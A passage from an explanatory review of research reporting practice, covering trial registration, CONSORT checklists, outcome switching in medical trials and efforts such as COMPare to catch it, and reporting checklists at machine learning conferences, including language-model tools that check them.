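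The rule relies on researchers' wish to publish in good journals, but they must register a trial before they have any results. Hopewell and colleagues credit the policy with a substantial increase in registrations, though coverage is still incomplete. In a 2014 survey that they cite, 78 of 168 leading medical journals stated that authors must have registered all recent trials. In a 2019 survey of surgical journals, 53 of 82 required registration before the trial began.

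Laws in the US, the UK and Europe also require researchers to post results on a registry within 12 months of a trial's end. For US trials, Zarin (2018), in *Deborah Zarin Chicago Fall 2017 Meeting Presentation*, lists the journal editors' requirement, a 2016 federal rule and a policy of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

Researchers can edit a registry entry while the trial is running, and are expected to keep it up to date. Every ClinicalTrials.gov record has a "History of Changes" link to a public archive of its earlier versions, and the record shows both the outcomes first registered and the current ones. Readers who compare the versions can therefore see what changed and when.

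The comparison works only if the original entry was specific. Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011, *The ClinicalTrials.gov results database*) found that 61 of 100 sampled registered outcomes did not specify the metric that the researchers planned to analyse. If an entry lists only "depression", the researchers can report any of the 16 analyses above without changing it. The full protocol specifies more of these details. Hopewell and colleagues recommend that a trial's steering committee sign it before any patient is assigned to a group, and that each later version record what changed, when and why.

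### Whether papers became more complete

The largest body of evidence comes from a Cochrane review, a type of systematic review with strict methods, which Turner and colleagues summarised in 2012. They collected 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of completeness: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding (keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment) and a total score.

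Papers in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

| Measure | Endorsing compared with non-endorsing journals | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding upcoming assignments from staff who enrol patients | 1.81 times as many adequate reports | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 times | 1.13 to 2.29 |
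| How they generated the random order | 1.59 times | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 times | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Total score | 0.68 standard deviations higher | 0.38 to 0.98 |

The definition of outcomes is not one of the five. Descriptions of the treatments were equally complete in both groups of journals, perhaps because researchers rarely leave out something so basic.

The evidence is weaker than the figure of 16,604 trials suggests. That figure covers all the comparisons in the review, but the comparison between journals used 29 evaluations, and the top row of the table rests on 2,396 trials. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so other causes may explain some of the difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors, and reporting may have been improving everywhere. Turner and colleagues rated the validity of many of the evaluations as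 low or unclear, and could not find out whether the journals enforced their own policies. Three of the review's five researchers had also led the development of CONSORT. Hopewell and colleagues, who lead it now, accept that this evidence cannot prove a causal effect, and that some of the improvement may be papers satisfying the checklist without becoming more informative.

Reporting was still poor ten years after CONSORT first appeared. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) states that 47% of papers in a sample of 616 trials from December 2006 did not define the primary outcome. Reporting has improved since then, but about two thirds of papers in recent samples from particular fields still lacked a complete definition.

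Later results vary widely by specialty. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis*, which covers trials for a group of rare blood vessel diseases, found that papers reported a median of 83% of the 2010 CONSORT items and that 97% defined their main outcomes. *Facelift Randomized Controlled Trials Compliance With CONSORT Checklist* found average compliance of 56%. Only 20% of the facelift papers reported a registration, and 30% met the item on the protocol.

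These figures cannot show whether the 2025 revision has helped, and early uses of the new list have been on trials published before it. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* applies it to nursing trials published between 2011 and 2024. *The Analgesic Effect of Extended Reality (XR) on Acute and Postoperative Pain*, a review of virtual reality for children in pain, gives scores of 72% to 82% for a group of trials, several of them from 2019 to 2023. Missing protocols and incomplete reports of harm were common. Because the trials came before the new rules, their scores are a baseline.

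### Checklists that nobody checks

The journals *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLoS One* require a completed CONSORT checklist and publish it with the paper. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, 2018) tested the accuracy of these checklists for 12 randomly chosen trials. Six trials needed a special version of the checklist, for example because they assigned whole groups of people to a treatment, but it was not used for any of them. For the other six, the researchers compared the checklist with the paper on six important items. Only one paper contained everything listed as reported in its checklist.

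In one case the authors had ticked the item on hiding upcoming assignments, which requires authors to describe the method. The paper said only that somebody had picked a card blindly for each participant, not how the researchers kept the assignment hidden until treatment began. The authors may have misunderstood the item. Blanco and colleagues also suspect that a completed checklist falsely reassures editors and reviewers. Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but these came from journals with an unusually open policy.

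Several teams have run randomised experiments to find out what does make papers more complete:

- Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, report, gave 41 students real trial protocols and asked them to write the methods section of a paper. For half of the topics, chosen at random, the students saw prompts and examples based on CONSORT.
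- In the WebCONSORT experiment, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues offered authors at 46 journals a checklist tailored to their type of trial when they revised their manuscripts.
- Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that papers often omit. They ran one experiment on trial results and another on protocols.
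- Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had a CONSORT specialist read manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open* and send the authors specific requests for whatever was missing.

| Experiment | Papers or writers analysed | Score with the intervention | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts while writing (Barnes and colleagues) | 41 writers | 7.1 out of 10 | 5.0 out of 10 |
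| Tailored checklist at revision (Hopewell and colleagues) | 197 papers | 51% | 47% |
| Reminder to reviewers, trial results (Speich and colleagues) | 243 papers | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Reminder to reviewers, protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 papers | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Specialist check (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 papers | 7.0 out of 8 | 5.7 out of 8 |

The writing prompts and the specialist check improved reporting, but the tailored checklist and the reminders made no clear difference. The students who used the prompts were not reporting their own trials, and the prompts did not significantly improve the section on outcomes, which was among the items that improved most after the specialist's check. An author who has written "improvement in depression" may think the item is complete until someone asks which scale was used and in which week it was measured.

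The specialist had spent two years working on reporting guidelines and needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to cover only eight items. The experiment included only 24 manuscripts, and editors rejected six before the authors could revise them, so Blanco and colleagues had to assume final scores for those six. Among the 18 that authors revised, the adjusted gain was 1.75 items out of 8. The gain almost disappeared under the least favourable assumptions about the rejected manuscripts.

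A journal may also fail to enforce its own checklist requirement. Before recruiting manuscripts, Blanco and colleagues noticed that *BMJ Open* editors occasionally sent trials out for review without the required checklist. They also cite a randomised experiment on ARRIVE, the equivalent guidelines for animal research, in which asking authors for a checklist produced no demonstrable improvement.

### More complete reports and better trials

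All these experiments measured what papers contain, which may improve without any change in how researchers run trials. For example, *The BMJ* began in 2014 to require authors to state whether patients had helped to plan or run the study, and its sister journals followed from 2018. Hopewell and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which about 80% of trial reports in these journals had such a statement, compared with estimates of 0% to 5% in journals with no explicit requirement. But only about 40% of the statements described any patient involvement.

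Such a disclosure still lets readers discount the result and helps later researchers do better, but it comes too late to improve the trial itself. Blanco and colleagues point out that authors can often repair an incomplete report during peer review but often cannot repair a flawed method. By then the patients have already taken part, so it is too late to replace a badly chosen primary outcome with a better one.

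Registration comes early enough to influence a trial, and Kaplan and Irvin looked for signs that it had changed results. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

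Kaplan and Irvin attribute the higher success rate in the earlier papers to researchers' freedom to measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been able to present those as their main results, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on whether the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome were among the 12.

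If this explanation is right, the treatments and trials could have been equally good in both periods. Registration would have led researchers to draw more honest conclusions, which matters a great deal to patients, but it would not have improved how they chose outcomes or ran trials.

Other changes may account for some or all of the drop. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less room for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that tougher comparisons were responsible, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They state that their data cannot establish a cause. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, nobody can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes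 around 2000.

The timing of registration is a further difficulty. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry predated publication, even if the trial had already enrolled patients. They dated the start of each trial from its earliest funding, and by those dates 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000. The public registry did not open until February 2000, so many of these researchers must have registered partway through, when some may already have known a good deal about how their trial was going.

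## Outcome switching in medical trials and the attempts to catch it

Outcome switching means changing a trial's registered outcomes in the published paper without telling readers. The paper may omit a registered primary outcome or report it as secondary. It may also present a secondary outcome, or an entirely new one, as primary. Sometimes only the time of measurement changes. A registry entry helps readers only if somebody compares it with the paper, and researchers who do this often find that the outcomes don't match.

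*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a meta-analysis by the TARG Meta-Research Group, quotes an example from eye research. The registered primary outcome was how sharply people could see after six months. In the study's publication, the primary outcome was the proportion who became short-sighted within three years.

### Why switching misleads

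The calculation for the 16 depression analyses applies to separate outcomes too. If a treatment does nothing and researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If 100 teams each tested an ineffective treatment on ten independent outcomes, about five would report a success if they kept to their registered primary outcomes, and about 40 would if they could pick their best result afterwards. A reader could not tell those 40 papers from honest successes, because each would present one primary outcome with a p-value below 0.05. A reader who knew about all ten outcomes could require a p-value below 0.005, which would return the overall chance of a false success to about 5%.

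Overlap between real outcomes lowers the 40% figure, but researchers may have a lot of freedom in how they define even a single outcome. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding, which gave p-values from below 0.001 to 0.89. The choice of definition could therefore have decided the trial's conclusion, though the reanalysis does not show that the original researchers chose theirs for its result.

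It is harder to establish whether researchers generally switch to outcomes with better results. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) found that trials with a changed primary outcome reported larger treatment effects, even after adjustment for other sources of bias. In the TARG meta-analysis, between 49% and 66% of the discrepancies that earlier researchers could classify favoured statistically significant results. The lower end of that range is roughly an even split, and some of the changes were probably innocent.

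### How common discrepancies are

The meta-analysis covers 89 articles that compared about 7,000 studies, nearly all of them medical, with their registrations or protocols. The table gives two ranges for each type of discrepancy, one for the estimated average and a much wider one in which the result of another survey would probably fall.

| Discrepancy | Share of studies, average (95% confidence interval) | Share in another survey (95% prediction interval) |
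|---|---|---|
| Any primary outcome discrepancy | 29–37% | 10–68% |
| Primary outcome missing from the paper | 6–12% | 1–43% |
| New primary outcome | 7–11% | 2–34% |
| Primary outcome demoted to secondary | 6–10% | 2–31% |
| Secondary outcome promoted to primary | 4–6% | 1–19% |
| Different time of measurement | 6–16% | 1–62% |
| Any secondary outcome discrepancy | 50–75% | 13–95% |

The prediction intervals are wide because the surveys' results varied far more than chance would explain. For primary outcomes, about 86% of the variation between surveys came from differences in their methods or in the trials they covered. The TARG researchers tested six possible explanations, including the discipline, the year and the type of document used for comparison, but none explained the variation. About a third of trials is therefore a fair average, but the rate in any particular field may differ widely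 from it.

The figure of one third also includes changes that researchers disclosed, so it does not measure outcome switching alone. The TARG researchers wanted to count only undisclosed changes, but 57 of the 89 articles did not report whether the changes were disclosed. In the articles that did, only 4% to 19% of the studies with a discrepancy disclosed any. If that range is typical, most of the third involved outcome switching.

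The figures could also be too low because a comparison with the latest version of a registry entry may miss a switch that researchers made in the registry too. Fifteen articles used the latest version, and 35 did not report which version they used.

More recent trials have not clearly done better. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, examined trials published between 2017 and 2021 in 12 journals on digestive and liver diseases. Of the 285 trials that identified a primary outcome, 76 (27%) had a discrepancy, most often in the time of measurement. Of the 282 trials in journals that required registration, 41 were not registered.

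### COMPare

Of the 89 articles in the meta-analysis, only one came from a project that tried to get the papers it checked corrected. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were on CONSORT's list of journals that endorse its rules.

For each trial, the team looked for a public protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, they used the last registry entry before that date. One researcher listed the outcomes and searched the paper for them, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated the comparison. This took one to seven hours per trial. If a paper disclosed a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

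Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The team wrote to the journal about each of these 58 trials within the journal's deadline for letters. The letters listed the discrepancies and pointed out the breach of CONSORT, without discussing the researchers' motives.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
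| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The figure of 87% reflects a strict standard, because the trials had an average of 12 registered secondary outcomes each and a single missing one was enough to require a letter. Only 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether. The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes, but its papers left out more than half of the planned secondary ones.

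Across the 67 trials, researchers also reported more than 400 outcomes that were not in the original plans, and disclosed only 13.7% of them as new. Each trial had an average of 5.4 undisclosed additions.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals* put theirs online at once, and *Annals* later printed two. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, although it gave readers only two weeks to submit one. By the end of the project, the *BMJ* had formally corrected one trial's outcomes and *Annals* had corrected a statement about access to a protocol. No other trial had received a correction. The team had hoped to keep monitoring the journals but stopped because of the workload and the rejections.

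### Objections from editors and trialists

*COMPare: Qualitative analysis of researchers' responses* (2019) examines the replies from 20 teams of trialists to the 23 published letters. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three regretted not having updated the registry to match their papers, although doing so would have made the switch harder to see.

The editors of *Annals* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because planned outcomes can turn out to be unsuitable. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT permits changes if researchers report and explain them. This answers the objection, since COMPare did not penalise disclosed changes. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol, and disclosed both. Trialists may have good reasons to revise an outcome, just as engineers may have good reasons to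 revise a reward during training.

PATHWAY-2, a trial of treatments for high blood pressure, had a better defence. Its researchers had fixed their outcomes before learning which patients had received which drug, so they could not have chosen the ones that favoured a particular treatment. The COMPare team answered that CONSORT covers any change after the trial begins. The timing is reassuring, as it was for the masked change in the heart trial, but only if the paper reports it. For PATHWAY-2, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from about the same time.

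Several editors dismissed the registries. *Annals* considered their entries often outdated or vague and preferred to rely on protocols, while *JAMA* said inaccurate entries were mainly a problem for the people running the registries. But COMPare had used protocols wherever it could, and none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol that predated the trial. When the team asked for a protocol that was listed in the trial's paper as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* later began to require that protocols be published alongside trials, which it said it had already planned to do.

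The *New England Journal* argued that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration and protocol. This is true, but the comparison can take up to seven hours, and few readers will spend that long. The journal also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was on the list of endorsing journals.

Editors and trialists also blamed lack of space. One team of cancer researchers said that word limits had kept them from fully describing two of their three primary outcomes, but their paper included 16 unplanned outcomes without disclosing that they were new.

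In one of the more technical disputes, researchers who had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years complained that COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome. Goldacre and colleagues replied that this followed CONSORT, and that the researchers had specified none of these time points before the trial. The complaint is fair about the totals, because scores taken three months apart from the same people are closely related, so 21 added outcomes are not 21 independent chances of a false positive. But researchers who can choose the time point can still pick the one with the most favorable result.

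In other replies, some trialists stressed that they had no motive to manipulate their findings, and the *Annals* editors saw nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials. The COMPare team agreed that much misreporting probably makes no difference to a trial's main finding, but argued that tolerating it helps hide the cases that do. They did not test whether any of the switches changed a conclusion, so their results do not show that 58 trials were misleading.

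The journals also questioned COMPare's accuracy. The *New England Journal* sent journalists a list of nine supposed errors in the assessments of two trials. The team said that all nine were unfounded, and that in one the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it ended. *JAMA* called the letters vague and repetitive, but published none of the more detailed ones that followed. From all the feedback, Goldacre and colleagues accepted two errors among 756 discrepancies. They were judging their own dispute, though they had published their assessment of every outcome so that others could check it.

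### Giving reviewers the registered outcomes

Letters to the editor come after publication, while peer reviewers can point out switched outcomes before it, but many never check for them. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial. Only a third had looked at the trial's registration, and the rest mostly said it was difficult or inconvenient to find. Of the reviewers who found discrepancies, 89% mentioned them in their reviews. It seemed reasonable to expect that reviewers would catch more switches if someone gave them the registered outcomes.

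Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at 13 medical journals in the PRE-REPORT experiment, described in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials*. The experiment used a stepped-wedge design, in which every journal starts without the intervention and the journals adopt it one after another in random order. Researchers can then compare each journal with itself before and after the change, while allowing for general changes over the year.

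Once a journal had adopted the intervention, its reviewers received a data sheet for each trial, which editors could also see. The sheet gave the dates of registration and first enrolment and the primary outcomes registered when enrolment began. The reviewers did not know they were in an experiment. Two assessors, who did not know which manuscripts had come with a sheet, then judged whether each published primary outcome matched one that the researchers had clearly defined and registered before enrolment.

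The experiment included 419 manuscripts, of which the journals published 173. The outcomes matched in 40 of the 105 papers reviewed without the sheet (38%) and 27 of the 68 reviewed with it (40%). After adjustment, the sheet was estimated to lower the share of matching papers by 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 15. The experiment provides no evidence that the sheet helped, though it can't rule out a modest benefit. Jones and colleagues had planned it to detect an 80% drop in mismatches, which is a large effect to expect from a data sheet.

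Late or missing registration may explain part of the result. Jones and colleagues reported at a conference on peer review that 49 of the 173 published trials had been registered late and seven had not been registered at all. These 56 papers counted as mismatches whatever the reviewers did, because nobody can register a trial in advance once it has started. Reviewers could have recommended rejection, but the journals did not clearly accept a smaller share of manuscripts on late-registered trials (36%) than on trials registered on time (47%). Of the 117 published trials registered on time, 67 already matched, so the sheet could have improved at most 50 papers across both phases of the experiment.

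The sheet also came with no instructions. It listed the registered outcomes but left reviewers to compare them with the manuscript. A reviewer busy assessing the treatment and the statistics could easily have ignored it. In the experiments by Speich and colleagues, reminding reviewers about commonly omitted items made no clear difference either.

### Assigning one reviewer to the task

In *Discrepancy review* (2022), the TARG researchers tried assigning one reviewer to check each manuscript only for differences from its registration. They did this for 21 manuscripts at two journals, one on nicotine and tobacco research and one on personality psychology. The reviewer sent the editor a list of recommended changes, meant to get discrepancies disclosed or removed. The team asked editors not to let the list affect their decision to publish.

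Their first method had reviewers compare the two documents on 18 points, including hypotheses, sample size and outcomes. For manuscripts based on clinical trial registrations, this took a median of 105 minutes. Many registrations were too vague for such a detailed comparison, and reviewers often disagreed about how serious a discrepancy was. The team switched to eight guiding questions, which cut the median to 28 minutes.

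The reviewers had made 59 comments on the 12 manuscripts that the journals published. Authors fully addressed 31 comments, partly addressed 10 and ignored 17. The remaining comment turned out to be unnecessary. Three papers accounted for 13 of the 17 ignored comments, and in one of them the cause was probably an editorial misunderstanding. Editors seldom asked the reviewer to check the revised manuscript, although doing so might have caught such cases.

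These results are encouraging but cannot show that the method reduces switching. The study had no comparison group, and one member of the team was editor-in-chief of the tobacco journal. Only two of the published papers were main reports of clinical trials. Neither had a discrepancy in its primary outcome, but both still had an undisclosed discrepancy in a secondary outcome after the review. Of the 18 journals the team approached, five agreed to take part and only two supplied manuscripts.

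The team proposed a randomised experiment to settle the question. They assumed that a third of papers would normally have a primary outcome discrepancy and guessed that a dedicated reviewer could reduce this to 10%. Detecting that difference would take 49 manuscripts in each group.

### Automated checking

Language models may make it much cheaper to check whether a trial's outcomes were changed. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* tested several models on ClinicalTrials.gov records, comparing the outcomes registered in advance with those in the results researchers later posted. The method detected 97% of the trials with a changed outcome, and 95% of the trials it flagged had one. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

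At these rates, if a third of 1,000 trials had changed an outcome, the method would find about 323 of the 333 changes and raise about 17 false alarms, for at most $1,800. Checking the same trials by COMPare's method would take 1,000 to 7,000 hours. However, registry results follow a standard format, while a journal paper may mention an outcome only in passing and under a different name. Both of COMPare's acknowledged errors involved outcomes of this kind.

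*RegCheck* (2026) presents a language-model tool for the harder task of comparing registrations with papers. Authors could also use it before submission, since some may not realise that their paper departs from the registered plan. Researchers at the Bennett Institute (2026), an Oxford research group, have aimed to adapt the tool to detect outcome switching under the CONSORT rules.

Automated checks could also deal with vague registrations, which limited both PRE-REPORT and the dedicated reviewers. The method tested on ClinicalTrials.gov entries found 91% of the incompletely defined outcomes, and 98% of the outcomes it flagged were incompletely defined. If registries ran such a check when an entry was submitted, researchers could fix the definition before enrolling patients.

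Making checks easier would not by itself get papers corrected. Registration has made outcome switching in trials detectable, but catching and correcting it has still required someone with the task of looking for it, the time to do so and the power to have the paper changed. The COMPare team took on the task and found the time, but needed editors to act on its letters. Nobody had asked PRE-REPORT's reviewers, who could influence papers before publication, to compare those papers with their registrations.

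## Reporting checklists at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. Several conferences now ask authors to complete a reporting checklist. Authors usually fill it in when they submit the paper, after training has finished, so it can't prevent a system from being trained badly. It can still get missing details published if authors answer accurately and someone reads the answers.

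### What authors fill in and who sees it

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, includes a checklist of 16 questions in its paper template. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each and justify the answer in one or two sentences. For a "yes", they point to the relevant part of the paper. If a paper lacks the checklist, the organisers reject it without review. Reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them can read the answers, and the conference publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper.

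NeurIPS does not generally treat a "no" on the checklist as grounds for rejection, and authors can explain the answer, for instance by saying that error bars would have taken too much computing time. It does warn that a "no" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well". An "N/A" is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available. According to the template, reviewers will weigh the checklist in their evaluation, but in its 2026 handbook NeurIPS only invites them to use it as a tool.

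The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language processing, has a form with 23 questions. Five are parent questions, such as whether the researchers used human annotators, and the other 18 ask for details. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system behind the form, also accepts a justified "no", but it rejects submissions without review if they systematically leave out justifications or references to sections.

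### Questions that touch on the objective

None of the 16 questions in the NeurIPS checklist mentions a reward function, discount factor, termination condition or time step, but nine could prompt researchers to report part of a task specification.

| Item | What it asks for | What it could reveal about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Theory | All assumptions behind each theoretical result | Conditions on the reward and discount factor, for theorems only |
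| 4. Reproducibility | The information needed to reproduce the main results | The whole specification, unless authors offer another route, such as access to the trained model |
| 5. Code and data | Open code and data, with instructions | The reward function as programmed, though "no" is acceptable |
| 6. Experimental details | Training details needed to understand the results, including hyperparameters (settings the researchers choose) and how they chose them | The discount factor, and perhaps how they tuned the reward |
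| 8. Computing resources | Computing used, and whether the project needed more than the paper reports | The existence of failed experiments, but not the rewards in them |
| 12. Existing assets | Source, licence and version of other people's code, data and models | The version of a standard environment, whose built-in reward readers can look up |
| 13. New assets | Documentation of anything the authors release | Details of a new environment or reward model, if they release it |
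| 14. Human participants | The full instructions to participants, and their pay | Rater instructions, if the authors collected the ratings |
| 16. Use of language models | A description of any language model that is an important or non-standard part of the method | The use of a language model as a grader, but not necessarily what text it receives |

The other seven questions cover the paper's claims, its limitations, error bars, the conference's ethics code, effects on society, safeguards for risky releases and approval by an ethics board. An author could admit doubts about a reward under limitations, but is not asked to.

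Items 4 and 6 come closest to requiring the reward function and its settings, but both leave authors considerable discretion. Item 6 covers only details "necessary to understand the results", and an author who always sets the discount factor to 0.99 may not think it necessary to mention. Under item 4, researchers who present a new language model can either give people access to it or explain how to reproduce it, so a company that offers access can answer "yes" while keeping its reward model and graders private.

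Only item 14 explicitly covers information that belongs in an RLHF specification. The ACL form has an equivalent question. But a team that trains on someone else's preference data has no participants of its own and could reasonably answer "N/A".

To close these gaps, NeurIPS would need to ask for the reward function with its weights and units, the discount factors of both the task and the algorithm, the events that end an episode, and the length of a time step. Even then, authors could complete the checklist without stating the true performance measure or checking that the reward ranks good behaviour above bad. The paper on CIRL, a driving system, reported its reward completely, so its authors could have answered "yes" to every question about reporting, even though the reward scored a crash above staying parked.

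*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as a claim about how predictable children's life outcomes are. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the items. The checklist can apply to studies that use RL, but it does not cover papers that mainly develop a method, as a typical NeurIPS paper does.

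Some REFORMS items would still be useful in RL. Authors must state the population or range of situations that their claim covers and justify why their data represent it. The researchers who tested traffic lights at one intersection would have had to explain why it could represent a city. Authors must also define the outcome variable and describe in detail every model they trained. In a prediction study, the outcome variable is what the model predicts, so defining it does not require an RL researcher to say what the agent is rewarded for in training.

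### Early evidence from 2019 to 2021

NeurIPS first required a checklist during review in 2019. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that 97% of submissions claimed to describe their mathematical setting, algorithm or model clearly. Authors seldom answer "no" to such a broad question, so the answer is almost useless for finding a missing discount factor. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper.

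Reviewers' reports also provided a check on one of the answers. According to Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, authors claimed to have provided code for 38.8% of the 2019 submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed the claim for only 27.7%. Reviewers may have overlooked some of the code, so some of the unconfirmed claims may be true.

Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, but that they had looked at it in only 2,255 and that it had helped in 1,315. They could easily have missed an error in how a program calculates its reward. The conference did increase code sharing, with 74.4% of accepted papers linking to code in their final versions, compared with less than half the year before. But Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the quality of the research.

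Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but the 664 submissions with "yes" throughout had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below the average for their conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered "yes" to everything just to get through the form, and that reviewers judged the papers by their contents.

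About 44.5% of submissions collected new data, and authors acknowledged that 14.1% of these (650 papers) did not describe how. The question gave instructions to annotators as an example of what to include, so this kind of omission would hide how raters had shaped an RLHF reward.

The checklist may still have improved reporting. Eight of ten items were more common in accepted papers than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. But researchers read the older papers themselves, while the newer figures rely on authors' own answers, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. Reporting rates then barely changed over the year the data covered.

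### Published answers at EMNLP 2025

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers because they thought authors would be more careful if anyone could check them. EMNLP, one of the ACL's conferences, did so for papers accepted in 2025. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the 3,214 checklists, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from a second track called Findings.

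In the main track, 281 checklists (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction, in which authors answered "no" to a parent question and "yes" to one of its follow-ups. The rate in Findings was 18.1%. (The abstract gives 6%, which does not match the paper's own counts.) Contradictions were most common in the questions about code, data and models, where they affected 9.5% of main-track papers.

In 77 of the main-track papers (4.3%), authors contradicted themselves about human annotators or participants. For example, they might say they used none and then report that an ethics board approved the work. A reviewer who read only the first answer would have no reason to look for the instructions given to raters.

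Many contradictions were probably slips, and the form could prevent them by disabling the follow-up questions after a "no". But contradictions are the only errors that a reader can detect from the checklist alone, and a false "yes" that fits the other answers goes unnoticed. Jinnath and Zhao linked the answers to the sections that authors cited, but did not systematically test whether those sections contained the promised information. They did come across papers that cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks, although it covered only technical problems. In 132 main-track checklists, authors cited the same few sections so often that checking the answers would be slow.

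Authors also gave little explanation for answering "no". Of 2,074 such answers, 213 had no justification and 721 had a justification of ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao call both groups, about 45% of the total, inadequate. They acknowledge that word count is a crude test, and one of the two model justifications in their appendix would fail it, at eight words long. The answers with no justification, about a tenth of the total, are firmer evidence of neglect.

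Authors handled the question on potential risks especially badly. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed it, and that 17.1% of those who had to justify a "no" left the space blank. Some papers may carry little risk, but readers cannot tell from a blank space whether the authors considered the question. As far as Jinnath and Zhao know, authors were aware that their answers would become public, so the prospect of publication alone did not make them careful.

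### A language model as checklist assistant

A program that compares the checklist with the paper could catch errors before submission. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, offered one to NeurIPS 2024 authors. For each of the 15 questions on that year's checklist, GPT-4 received the paper, the authors' answer and justification, and the conference's guidelines. It returned comments and a score, which the program displayed to authors as either "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

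Authors volunteered 234 submissions, and the assistant flagged 8 to 13 checklist answers in each as needing improvement. Flagging most of the list every time makes it hard to pick out a serious omission. Still, about 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant found it useful, and a similar share planned to change their paper or checklist. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant took a discussion of "interpretability" to mean that the study involved human subjects.

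Most of the changes authors described were to the checklist. Fourteen said they would improve their justifications, but only six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. When authors submitted the same paper twice, they revised at least one justification in 39 of 40 cases, and more than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length. A longer justification does little to help a reader if the paper still omits the missing setting.

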